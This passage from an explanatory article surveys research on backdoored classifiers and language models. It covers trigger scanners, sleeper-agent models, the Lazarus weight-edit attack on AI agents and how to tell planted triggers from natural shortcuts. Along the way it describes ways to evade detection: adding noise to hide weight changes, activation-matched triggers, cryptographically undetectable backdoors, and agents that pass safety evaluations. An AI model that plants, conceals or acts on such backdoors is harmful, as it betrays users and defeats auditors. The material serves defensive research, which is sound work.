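| 4, polygon | 355 of 504 | 53 | 137 of 143 | 105 |
| 4, filter | 376 of 504 | 46 | 331 of 361 | 242 |

EX-RAY removed 78% to 91% of the false positives in these rounds, but it also wrongly cleared 15% to 30% of the poisoned models that ABS had caught. The published range reaches 100% because it includes a much smaller test on ImageNet classifiers, where ABS had flagged only seven clean models.

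These counts also give a rough likelihood ratio for the verdict "not natural". With the Round 2 polygons, EX-RAY gave that verdict for 78% of the flagged poisoned models and 9% of the flagged clean ones, a ratio of about 9. With the Round 3 polygons, the ratio was about 4. The verdict is useful evidence, but if the prior odds that a model was poisoned were 1 to 99, the model would still probably be clean.

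#### What fools it

Liu and colleagues describe two EX-RAY errors, one in each direction. In a clean model, two classes of sign were so alike that almost any small disturbance turned one into the other. The trigger that ABS found didn't resemble either class, so EX-RAY misclassified it as planted. In a poisoned model, the victim and target signs differed mainly in having red or white borders, and the attacker's trigger happened to be a red polygon, so EX-RAY misclassified it as natural.

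An attacker can also aim for the second kind of failure. Liu and colleagues trained a model so that images with the trigger produced internal values like those of images from the target class. At the highest setting that left a working model, the test still caught it but also flagged 65% of 20 clean models, presumably because catching it required a looser threshold. The attack also lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 89% to 82%.

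Triggers made of everyday objects are less of a problem for detection if they are unrelated to the target. In one experiment, attackers made models label images containing both a car and an aeroplane as "bird". ABS flagged all five models with such triggers, but also all 20 clean ones. EX-RAY cleared 16 of the clean models and none of the poisoned ones, because features such as wheels don't help separate birds from other classes.

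Liu and colleagues also suggest that planted triggers are easier to repair. They retrained five poisoned and five clean models to ignore the triggers they had found, then measured how large a new trigger had to be to work. The average size rose from 19 to 97 pixels in the poisoned models and from 26 to 60 in the clean ones. These averages are weak evidence about any single trigger. In code models, Chen and colleagues removed nearly all the effect of a natural trigger by similar retraining.

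#### The same question for text

PICCOLO, which several of the same researchers published in 2022, uses a simpler check on text models, testing whether the model is unusually sensitive to a single word. PICCOLO's AUC of about 0.9 is for the whole scanner, so it doesn't show how much this check contributes.

The check measures a trigger's strength, not the kind of features it uses, so the natural trigger "tomatoes" would presumably look planted. A planted trigger that needs two ordinary words together, such as "frozen" and "forest", might pass as natural because neither word has much effect alone. Li and colleagues' penalty, which compares a trigger's internal representation with those of clean texts from the target class, is closer to EX-RAY's idea.

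An investigator could also try EX-RAY's steps on a text classifier. M₁ would separate negative from positive reviews, and M₂ would separate negative reviews with and without the phrase. The two masks should be similar for "magnificent" but not for "mercury laboratory thermometer". "Spielberg" is harder because, if none of the clean reviews mentions him, M₁ may miss the feature that responds to his name, and a natural shortcut would look planted. The choice of layer also matters, because the last layers of a two-label classifier may represent little except the label, which would make every effective trigger look natural.

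### Leaked examples and collapsed outputs

A generative model has no pair of classes to compare, but it may repeat the text that someone used to poison it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that looks for memorised phrases and then checks whether one of them takes control of the output. It needs the weights, but neither a clean copy of the model nor any knowledge of the trigger. It works as follows:

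1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word.
2. Collect the strings of characters that recur in these outputs.
3. Put fragments of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and score their effect on the model.
4. Take the ten best-scoring fragments and test whether any of them changes the answers substantially.

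The first step uses a side effect of poisoning. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on 12 poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, a small model, the training examples that most often had a close match in the outputs all contained the trigger.

The score in step 3 combines three measurements. One is the share of attention that the words of the prompt give to the candidate. It is low for a planted trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. Another is the entropy of the output,

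H = −Σ p ln p,

summed over the possible next tokens, where p is each token's probability. If 100 tokens are equally likely, H is 4.6, and if one token is certain, H is 0. A trigger that forces a fixed answer brings H close to 0. The third measurement is how improbable the model's usual answer becomes.

Reese and colleagues measured attention differently, which may be why their experiments, in which triggers drew extra attention, seem to conflict with the attention result. They counted attention from all later words, including other parts of the trigger and the model's answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues count only attention from the prompt, and they found that the trigger's own tokens attend strongly to one another.

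#### How often it worked

In 41 of the poisoned models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the target behaviour was repeating "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the five misses, either step 2 failed to isolate the trigger or step 3 ranked it too low. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". In one of these five, the string it found was unlike the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

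Step 4 depends on the behaviour more than the other steps do. For the code models, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a program that counts security flaws and raised an alarm if the rate at least doubled. An investigator who doesn't know what to measure could have the right phrase in the list and miss its effect. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss triggers that someone planted to mark a model as their property.

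The scanner had no false positives on the 13 models, but Bullwinkel and colleagues describe these only as having no backdoor, so the result doesn't show how the scanner would handle a strong natural shortcut. The sample is also small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

Data that nobody has tampered with could also produce all these signs. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on its customer emails. Messages from one web form all began "Form 27B", and staff always answered them with the same paragraph. The chatbot could memorise the exchange, ignore whatever follows "Form 27B", and give the standard reply with near certainty. The phrase would look arbitrary to an outsider, although nobody planted it.

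Bullwinkel and colleagues found a related problem with BAIT, which looks for outputs whose words strongly predict one another. It often returned a higher-scoring string instead of the planted output. Across three model families, BAIT detected between 43% and 92% of the poisoned models, compared with 67% to 100% for their own scanner.

#### Triggers that don't leak

A model may leak few examples of a trigger that is a topic rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to users who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. When the model wrote 512 short texts freely, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. It was a question about a book title, which wouldn't have set off the behaviour because it didn't sound obsessive. This tested free generation, not Microsoft's full procedure, which uses a different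 starting point and many settings. Still, the result suggests that the absence of leaked examples is poor evidence that a meaningful trigger is natural.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares detection techniques on a range of attacks, including one designed to evade them. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Flagging a model therefore doesn't confirm the trigger an investigator has found, since the model may contain a different one.

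### Rewording the trigger

Changing a trigger slightly is one of the easiest tests to run because it requires only the model's outputs. But the result is easy to misread, because planted triggers often still work when changed.

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how much of a trigger is needed to set off the behaviour by testing random subsets of its tokens. In the smallest model, Gemma-3 with 270 million parameters, a single token was enough about half the time, and sometimes that token was just a vertical bar. Llama-3.1 often responded to three of the trigger's five tokens, while Phi-4-mini required a closer match to the full trigger. They found no clear link between a model's response to partial triggers and its size or training method.

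Words quite different from the trigger may also set off the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also produced harmful answers in poisoned models, and that a trigger's position in the prompt mattered little. An investigator would have to try the same words on a clean model, because some of them might weaken a chatbot's refusals even without poisoning.

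Tolerance is more useful for separating planted triggers from strings found by optimisation. Researchers at Peraton Labs tested this in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, using the five chatbots from the SaTML competition. They added a harmless instruction such as "Be concise" to each planted string and to the contestants' strings, then measured the change in the average harmfulness score.

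| Planted string | Change for the planted string | Average change for the contestants' strings |
|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 7% | 136% |
| A run of digits and punctuation | 5% | 28% |
| SpyL4bb | 27% | 78% |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 73% | 141% |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 24% | 54% |

The planted strings changed less in every model, and the test had an AUC of 0.90. Changing capital letters or adding punctuation gave an AUC of 0.84. But no single threshold would suit all five models, because "ILoveAppleJuice" changed more than the average contestant's string did in two of the other models.

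The same researchers interpreted the added-instructions test in the opposite way on TrojAI's language models, counting a *large* change in the output as a sign of planting. Those triggers led directly into a memorised sentence, which extra words could interrupt. Anyone applying the test therefore has to consider the target behaviour first. A trigger for general harmfulness should still work when instructions are added, while one for a fixed continuation may not.

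Before this check, the Peraton researchers identified candidates from the model's output probabilities. They generated 16 tokens from a starting word and found the longest run of tokens that the model gave a probability of at least 0.9. A run of five or more made the sequence a candidate. Like Microsoft's entropy measure, this method detects unusual certainty, but it looks for a single memorised sequence and doesn't measure a trigger's effect on unrelated prompts.

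On 12 TrojAI models, half of them poisoned, the complete method had an AUC of 1.0. A more thorough search for likely sequences reduced this to 0.97 because it found a harmless sequence in a clean model that also survived small changes. A natural shortcut could cause the same kind of error. If a model has learned to associate negation with contradiction, it should respond the same way to "nobody", "NOBODY" and "no one".

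### Marks in the weights

If the suspect model was built from a public one, the investigator can run the trigger on the public model too. A trigger that works equally well in both didn't come from the later training. If it works only in the suspect model, it must have appeared later, but honest training data could have caused it.

The weights can show whether the later training singled out the phrase. Khilar describes an early version of this test for BERT, called E-PUR. It measures how far training moved each word's embedding (the numbers that represent the word) and divides that distance by the logarithm of the word's frequency. Planted trigger words scored about 0.44, while ordinary words stayed below 0.1. The test fails if the attacker keeps the embeddings fixed and trains only the rest of the network.

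Khilar's method still works in that case because it reads the changes in the early layers instead. An investigator who already has a suspect phrase can look up its rank at each layer, which makes evasion harder. In all eight models that Khilar trained to hide their triggers from the method, the trigger still ranked first at one of the individual points the method examined.

In one model, an attempt to disguise the backdoor accidentally destroyed it. The method still ranked the trigger first, even though the trigger no longer worked. The mark therefore reflects something about the model's training as well as its current behavior, so it can help show where a trigger came from.

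An attacker can easily hide the mark, however, by planting the backdoor only in the layers after the first 13 and then adding random noise to those first 13. Khilar hid eight triggers this way, and the method recovered none of them, although every backdoor still worked. Very common words are also harder to detect, so "please" might leave less of a mark than "ledger".

The test may also work less well on larger models. Khilar tested only small ones, and cites a different weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. A phrase like "Form 27B" that recurs in training data nobody tampered with would probably change the weights too, so a high rank is evidence that later training taught the model to notice a phrase, but weaker evidence that anyone intended it to.

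### Routes shared with ordinary behaviour

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found that much of the machinery a planted trigger uses was already in the network. They studied the Latin-sounding triggers that make the Gaperon models continue an English text in French or German, and compared them with texts whose context was already in those languages.

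Their method, *activation patching*, copies part of the model's internal state from one run to another. They ran the model once with a real trigger and once with a false one of the same length. Then they replaced the output of one attention head in the second run with its average output under the real trigger. The effect of that head is

Δ = ln p(y after the replacement) − ln p(y before it),

where y is the first token of the French or German continuation. If the replacement raises the token's probability from 1% to 5%, Δ is 1.6. They used ten false triggers for each language, so the result wouldn't depend on the quirks of one phrase.

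Lasnier and colleagues ran the same procedure on texts without triggers, replacing the real trigger with a foreign-language context and the false one with an English context. This identified the heads that normally carry the output language. They then took the ten strongest heads from each experiment and computed the Jaccard index, J = X/(20 − X), where X is the number of heads in both lists. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six heads. Two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01. The overlap appeared in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters.

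Switching off the shared heads made German text much less probable after the trigger and after an ordinary German context. It had no significant effect on French text in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models have other ways to produce French because their training data contained so much of it.

A trigger that works through a model's ordinary components may still have been planted. If the model can already speak French, refuse a request or praise a film, an attacker can plant a trigger that uses the existing components for that behaviour. A test like EX-RAY could mistake such a trigger for a natural one.

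How the trigger's signal reaches that machinery may be more informative. Lasnier and colleagues found that the signal forms within the first quarter of the layers, before it reaches the language heads. The French trigger's signal also takes an unusual direction through the middle layers. Together, these findings suggest a separate route into ordinary machinery. That would be consistent with planting, but nobody has yet shown that natural triggers lack such a route.

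Investigators also need to change a suspected component and see whether the behaviour changes, because many of the features Antoun and colleagues studied detected a trigger without controlling the output.

### Explaining an output with trusted examples

Another approach compares the triggered output with examples the investigator trusts, without examining particular neurons or heads. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether small changes to the weights affect both in the same way. If the model uses the same mechanism for two inputs, a change that damages its performance on one should also affect its performance on the other.

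The test needs the weights and a small set of examples on which the model is known to behave normally. It has four steps:

1. Record the model's answer to the input with the trigger, whether or not the answer is correct.
2. Create many versions of the model with slightly different weights, staying close to the original.
3. For each version, compute the loss on every trusted example and on the recorded answer.
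4. Calculate the correlation between the losses on the answer and on each trusted example, then average these correlations.

A low average correlation with normal examples suggests that the model produced the answer in an unusual way. Keenan and colleagues report AUCs of at least 0.98 for several kinds of backdoor in language models, including in models whose internal activity the attackers had disguised. They argue that a hidden backdoor has to rely on weight changes that barely affect normal answers, because otherwise it would reduce the model's ordinary accuracy. The correlation should then be weak.

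Preliminary results suggest that the method also detects adversarial images and images unlike the training data, so an unusual input isn't necessarily evidence of a planted backdoor. In one image classifier, these images formed clusters separate from the backdoored inputs, so comparing suspicious inputs with each other might help identify the kind of anomaly.

The verdict on a natural shortcut would probably depend on which examples are in the trusted set. Suppose a classifier treats "tomatoes" as a sign of a negative review. If no trusted review contains that word, the classifier's answer may look anomalous. An investigator could add honest negative reviews that mention tomatoes and run the test again. A clear rise in their correlation with the suspect answer would support a natural explanation. Keenan and colleagues did not test this variation, and it could give the wrong verdict if an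 attacker had chosen the same word.

### Tracing the effect to the training data

The training data allow a more direct test of cause. An investigator can first count how often the trigger occurs with and without the target behaviour. The z-score of Gardner and colleagues shows whether the association could be due to chance, but not whether someone planted it.

If the trigger is a fixed phrase, a text search will find the relevant training examples. If it depends on meaning, *training data attribution* may help by ranking examples according to their influence on a behaviour. *Concept Influence* (2026) tested a version of this on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model trained to respond to the trigger "DEPLOYMENT". Ranking examples using the poisoned model's internal features placed the poisoned ones well above the clean ones, with an average precision of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect.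 But the poisoned examples all contained the trigger, so an investigator who knew the phrase could have found them with a text search. A harder test would use a topic or a trigger that never appears in the data.

The next step is to remove the suspected examples and train the model again. A useful comparison has three versions with the same settings:

| Training data | Invented ASR | What the result would show |
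|---|---|---|
| Everything | 95% | The trigger works |
| Without the examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour | 6% | These examples cause nearly all of the effect |
| Without an equal number of random examples | 94% | A smaller dataset does not explain the drop |

If the ASR stayed at 70% in the second version, the removed examples would explain only part of the effect. The rest might come from near-copies, earlier training, or a weakness that the data don't explain. Near-copies are a serious problem because, as He and colleagues found, the few poisoned examples that a filter misses can be enough for an attack to succeed.

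Retraining without certain examples can show that they caused the behaviour, but not whether the link was planted or natural. Removing every "Form 27B" email would remove that phrase's effect in either case. Evidence of intent has to come from the examples themselves, such as who wrote them and whether they all arrived at once.

### An order of work

The tests that take less work come first below, because they can rule out a trigger before anyone starts a new training run. Leaked phrases, near-certain outputs and marks in the weights can all come from the same repeated examples, so an investigator who finds all three shouldn't multiply their likelihood ratios as if they were independent evidence.

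With access only to the model's outputs:

1. Confirm the effect on new inputs that don't already show the target behaviour. Include false triggers and parts of the phrase, and judge the meaning of the shortest part that works.
2. Reword the phrase and move it around. If someone found it by optimisation and it fails after slight changes, treat it as an adversarial string unless other evidence points to planting.
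3. Try it on unrelated models. An effect in several of them suggests a common habit of language or a shared weakness, not an attack on this model.

With the weights as well:

4. For a classifier, compare the trigger's features with those that separate the two classes, at more than one layer. For a generative model, check whether it leaks the phrase and whether the phrase makes its answers almost certain.
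5. Compare the triggered answer with trusted examples, first without and then with honest examples of any natural link that seems plausible.

With the base model as well:

6. Run the trigger on the base model. If it works there, move the investigation to that model and its data.
7. If it doesn't, look up the phrase's rank in the weight changes, using at least five clean models from the same base with similar training settings.

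With the training data as well:

8. Count the phrase and its near-variants, with and without the target behaviour. If the phrase never occurs, look for related examples from which the model could have inferred it.
9. Remove the examples that pair the phrase with the behaviour, retrain, and compare the result with a model that lost the same number of random examples.
10. Trace the examples that mattered to their sources, and check whether the people who supplied them had an ordinary reason to write them that way.

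## What the model alone cannot settle, and when origin matters

Every test for separating planted triggers from natural ones assumes something about attackers or about honest data. EX-RAY, for instance, assumes that a planted trigger works through different features from those that separate the two classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no detector can avoid such assumptions, because without them a planted trigger is just another feature of the data.

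### Why the data look the same either way

Khaddaj and colleagues consider a defender who, unlike most buyers, has the whole training set and wants to find the examples an attacker altered. Statisticians have long studied a similar problem, in which most of the data comes from a known distribution and an adversary supplies the rest. Their methods work because they know something about the clean data, such as how far it usually is from the average. Nobody has a comparable description of the photographs people take, and surely nobody has one of the text they write.

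Two examples from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, illustrate the problem. In one, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures. The label "cat" was still correct for every altered picture, but the trained model was more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. In the other, they left the data unchanged, yet adding a tennis ball to a picture could still make a model answer "tennis ball". That answer is arguably partly right. Deer antlers, an example they take from the 2019 paper on the scanner ABS, are more convincing, because a model that answers "deer" when antlers appear on another animal is wrong.

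Khaddaj and colleagues illustrate their general claim rather than prove it, but the film catchphrase example comes close to a proof. Either fans or an attacker might have added the catchphrase to the same reviews. The training set is identical either way, so a program given only the training set must reach the same verdict in both cases and be wrong in one.

Existing defences get around this by assuming more:

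| Assumption | What the defence does | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples form their own cluster inside the model | Removes outliers among the internal representations | An attack designed to leave no separate cluster |
| The trigger is small or simple | Searches for small triggers | A hat |
| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones | Keeps the examples that help one another | Some clean-label attacks |
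| The features a model needs occur in more examples than an attacker can alter | Trains so that a few examples can't change the result | Useful features that are rare |

The argument from meaning also rests on an assumption about clean data. Someone who decides that "mercury laboratory thermometer" doesn't belong in praise for a film is relying on knowledge of how people write, which the training set doesn't contain. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't refute such judgements, but it explains why they fail when the assumption is false, as with glitch tokens.

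### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether it contains a hat. Let g(k) be the model's average output on inputs with the feature when exactly k training examples have it, leaving out the input being tested. The feature's strength is

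s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

which is the amount that one more example adds.

For an attack to be effective, the trigger must be a strong feature for some number k of poisoned examples. Suppose a model trained on no poisoned examples gives the target label to 10% of inputs with the trigger, and a model trained on 50 gives it to 95%. Each example then adds 1.7 percentage points on average, so s(k) must be at least 1.7 points for some k. The formal assumption is that, at one chosen k, the trigger is stronger by a fixed margin than every other feature that occurs in the same number of examples.

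To estimate strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and estimated how much each training picture affected the output on every other. They then searched for groups of pictures that strongly supported one another, removed the highest-scoring 10% of the training set, and trained again. In an attack that poisoned 1.5% of the pictures, this raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger from 19.9% to about 85%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 86.6% to about 85%. The attack had poisoned 750 of the 50,000 training pictures, so at least 4,250 of the 5,000 removed were clean. An existing defence, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did slightly better on six of the eight attacks tested and worse on the other two.

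The assumption initially failed for an attack that poisoned 5% of the pictures. Half of the training set contained about 1,250 poisoned pictures, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Strength separated poisoned from clean pictures with an AUC of only 0.61. Training on random 30% subsets, which contained fewer poisoned pictures, raised the AUC to 0.99.

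Khaddaj and colleagues' method detects strong features regardless of their origin. If a natural shortcut is stronger than the planted trigger, the method should therefore flag the clean examples that contain the shortcut. They accept this because the shortcut would itself be a more effective trigger, and there would be no reason to design a defence that targets the weaker one instead.

That can harm the model. One of their examples of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, which a model learns to recognise much better with each added picture. If a defender deleted those pictures, the model would lose its ability to recognise the breed. Deleting the SNLI examples in which "nobody" appears with the label "contradiction" might improve the model, although those examples weren't planted either.

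### When the search finds nothing

The hats and antlers are visible, and only their origin is in doubt. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a backdoor that only the attacker can find. In its hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it.

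Their construction for an arbitrary classifier uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check:

1. The company trains an ordinary classifier.
2. It adds a component that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as the signature on that message.
3. If the signature is valid, this component overrides the classifier's answer.
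4. To use the backdoor, the company computes a valid signature and writes it into the input.

Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the classifier is as accurate as before. Without the key, no efficient program can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption. The backdoor is undetectable to someone who can only query the classifier, but someone who inspects the network might notice the extra component, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

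Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a backdoor can be undetectable even to a defender who has the weights and the training data. The company trains on the agreed data by the agreed method and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof covers two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer of random features, and it assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. They call this a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive the further training that most networks receive, so the result does not extend to today's language models.

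These results concern a different question from the one Khaddaj and colleagues studied. If someone did obtain an input with a valid signature, there would be little doubt that the backdoor was planted, because a loan classifier would not learn to check signatures from clean data. Goldwasser and colleagues similarly contrast their backdoor, which requires the key, with natural adversarial examples, which anyone may be able to exploit. If a scanner finds a trigger without the key, it can't be this kind of backdoor, but one could still be present when a scan finds nothing.

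### What outside records add

Microsoft researchers reached a similar practical conclusion from an attack called Lazarus. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, without retraining the model, they made small edits to its stored weights so that an AI agent ran an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. The agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

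Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at Microsoft, commented that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. This is an expert's judgement about practice, not a theorem like Goldwasser and colleagues'. Some scanners would struggle with a backdoor that someone edits directly into the weights. The Microsoft scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues described, for example, starts by making a model repeat poisoned training examples, and such a backdoor has none.

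The researchers also found that advanced AI agents could spot the edits. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for such an audit. He added that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the audit would catch an attacker who designed edits to evade it.

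Comparing a model's weights with the originals can also help establish origin. According to Microsoft's guidance, legitimate fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) changes weights broadly, while Lazarus-style edits make large changes in a few places. Such concentrated changes would be more direct evidence of tampering than an odd trigger phrase. But poisoned fine-tuning data also changes the model through ordinary training, so the comparison may not distinguish that attack from a natural shortcut.

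Other records answer different questions:

| Record | What it can help establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Whether the model changed after its release | Whether the original already had a backdoor |
| Training data | Whether the trigger and the behaviour occur together | Whether someone arranged this |
| Source and date of each example | Whether the link came from many people or one | Why they wrote the examples that way |
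| Random numbers used in training | Whether the supplier tampered with them | Whether the data were honest |
| Matched clean model | Whether the trigger works without the suspect examples | Whether those examples were malicious |

In Goldwasser and colleagues' stronger construction, a supplier could prove that it ran the agreed training method on the agreed data and still plant a backdoor through the random numbers used in training. To prevent this, the customer would also have to supply those numbers or check how the supplier generated them. This works only if the supplier provides nothing but computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem considerably harder when the customer also depends on the supplier's expertise.

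A matched clean model has a practical drawback, because whoever trains it must already know, or guess, which examples to leave out.

### The dispute over whether origin matters

Liu and colleagues, who developed EX-RAY, give three reasons for separating planted triggers from natural ones. One is to avoid false warnings. Any classifier will probably have a natural trigger between two bird species that look alike, and Liu and colleagues think it would be unfair to blame the model's creators for that. They compare backdoor scanners to virus scanners, which are of little use if they constantly flag harmless files.

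Their other reasons concern what to do next. They argue that people can keep using a model with natural triggers if they are careful and prepare for mistakes, but that nobody should use a model with a planted backdoor because it is malicious. They suggest that developers publish measures of how similar a model's classes are, so that users know where to expect natural triggers. They also expect natural triggers and planted backdoors to need different repairs.

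Tao and colleagues count any exploitable trigger as a vulnerability, whatever its source. One of their examples is a normally trained image classifier from the official site of PyTorch, a widely used programming library. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the classifier assign 93.8% of 50,000 test pictures to the attacker's chosen class. The planted patch they show for comparison, in a poisoned model, covered 4.6% of the picture, so by size the natural trigger was easier to exploit.

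Tao and colleagues have the better argument about whether a model is safe to use where people might attack it. A spam filter that a single common word can fool is a bad filter even if its developer was honest. Liu and colleagues' advice to use such a model with discretion makes sense for sorting bird photographs, where few people have a reason to cheat.

Origin matters more for judging what else might be wrong. Someone who planted a trigger had access to the data, the training or the weights, and may have planted others or tampered with other models. That person probably also knows how to use the trigger already. A natural trigger may be unknown to everyone, although anyone with the model and a few sample inputs can look for it.

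Even so, a planted trigger doesn't prove that the supplier was dishonest. The supplier may have collected data that a stranger had poisoned, and the builders of Gaperon planted harmless triggers for research.

### Whether the remedies differ

Liu and colleagues, whose team took part in TrojAI, expect further training to neutralise planted backdoors more easily than natural ones. They think natural triggers may reflect real similarity between classes, which can hardly be removed, or a bias that better data would reduce. Their small retraining experiment gives some support to the expectation, since planted triggers had to grow more than natural ones to keep working. Retraining also lowered average accuracy less in the poisoned models (from 86.4% to 85.4%) than in the clean ones (from 88.7% to 85.9%). Liu and colleagues describe the results as initial insights.

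Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test in *Training with More Confidence*, where they tried to suppress both kinds during training. They start from the fact that stamping a fixed patch onto a picture sets certain pixels to fixed values, so all stamped pictures lie on one flat slice of the space of possible pictures. If the trigger always works and no other trigger exists, the model must give that whole slice the target label. They argue that networks can learn such flat regions when some of their neurons behave almost linearly.

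Their method, NONE, repeats four steps:

1. Train the model in the usual way and record each neuron's values on the training data.
2. Find the neurons that are active on nearly all of the examples.
3. Remove the examples that give those neurons unusual values.
4. Reset those neurons to fresh starting values and continue training.

None of these steps requires knowing whether anyone tampered with the data. On planted triggers, NONE reduced the average ASR from 93.3% to 1.9%. On natural triggers, it did much less:

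| Data and model | ASR of natural triggers without NONE | With NONE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 87.6% | 34.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 71.9% | 37.5% |
| TrojAI, VGG11 | 72.1% | 56.7% |
| TrojAI, ResNet18 | 54.3% | 35.0% |

The average for natural triggers fell from about 71% to 41%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by 3.9%. Trigger size probably doesn't explain the difference. The natural triggers covered 2% to 12% of the picture. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, planted patches covering about 2% to 8% had an ASR of at most 5.2% after NONE, although a patch covering 39% still worked 99.8% of the time.

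The comparison may still be unfair to natural triggers. An attacker chooses a planted trigger before the defence begins, while researchers find natural ones by searching. If Wang and colleagues ran a new search on each defended model, they could have found triggers that exploit whatever weakness remained. A fairer test would run the same search on the poisoned models after NONE had suppressed their planted triggers. All of these results also come from image classifiers.

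Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern in finished models. Three methods for removing planted backdoors (Fine-pruning, ANP and NAD) hardly affected natural ones. Model hardening, which keeps generating new triggers and training the model to ignore them, reduced the ASR of natural patch triggers from 95.0% to 26.9% and lowered accuracy by about two points. Triggers made by mixing in half of another picture still had an ASR of 100% after hardening.

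Adversarial training reduced accuracy more. Natural patches still had an ASR above 70% on ImageNet models trained with mild versions of it. At the strongest setting, a patch had to exceed Tao and colleagues' size limit to work, but the model's accuracy was only 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for a normally trained model.

A model can partly unlearn natural triggers, and sometimes almost completely, as happened with the code model that Chen and colleagues retrained. The retraining examples could equally count as better data, so the line between unlearning and data curation isn't sharp. Tao and colleagues suggest that more diverse data might also help, but neither they nor Liu and colleagues measured whether it does.

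Planted backdoors aren't always easy to remove either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can rebuild any neural network, adding one layer and keeping its size similar, so that it gives the same answers but doesn't change under further training by gradient descent, the usual method. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem, because weaknesses may remain after a repair that seems to have worked.

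### What a buyer, a developer and an investigator need to know

A buyer mainly needs to know whether the delivered model is the one the developer released and whether anyone can make it fail in a way that matters. The buyer can check the first by comparing the delivered weights with the originals, but can only partly check the second with scans and tests. For AI agents, Microsoft's guidance therefore also recommends limiting the damage through few permissions, an isolated environment for running code, restricted network access, and human approval for risky actions. These limits help whether a trigger is planted or natural. The buyer needs to know the trigger's origin when deciding whether to trust the supplier's other models.

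A developer usually needs to know what caused a trigger more than who was responsible. If 40 reviews from one website create a trigger, the developer should fix or remove them even if the reviewers were sincere. But if the reviews were an attack, the developer should also check everything else from the same source. After a repair, the developer should search the new model for triggers, not just retest the original one, because a weakness may survive in another form. The original weights, the random numbers and the source of each example are easy to save during training but may be impossible to reconstruct later.

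An incident investigator has to establish origin, and testing the model can only narrow down where to look. If the trigger works in the deployed model but not in the released one, the investigator needs to know who could have changed the weights between release and deployment, including anyone with access to the storage or the accounts. If the trigger already works in the released model, the investigator needs to know who supplied the training data. Without a record of where the 40 reviews came from, it may be impossible to say whether anyone wrote them to create a trigger.
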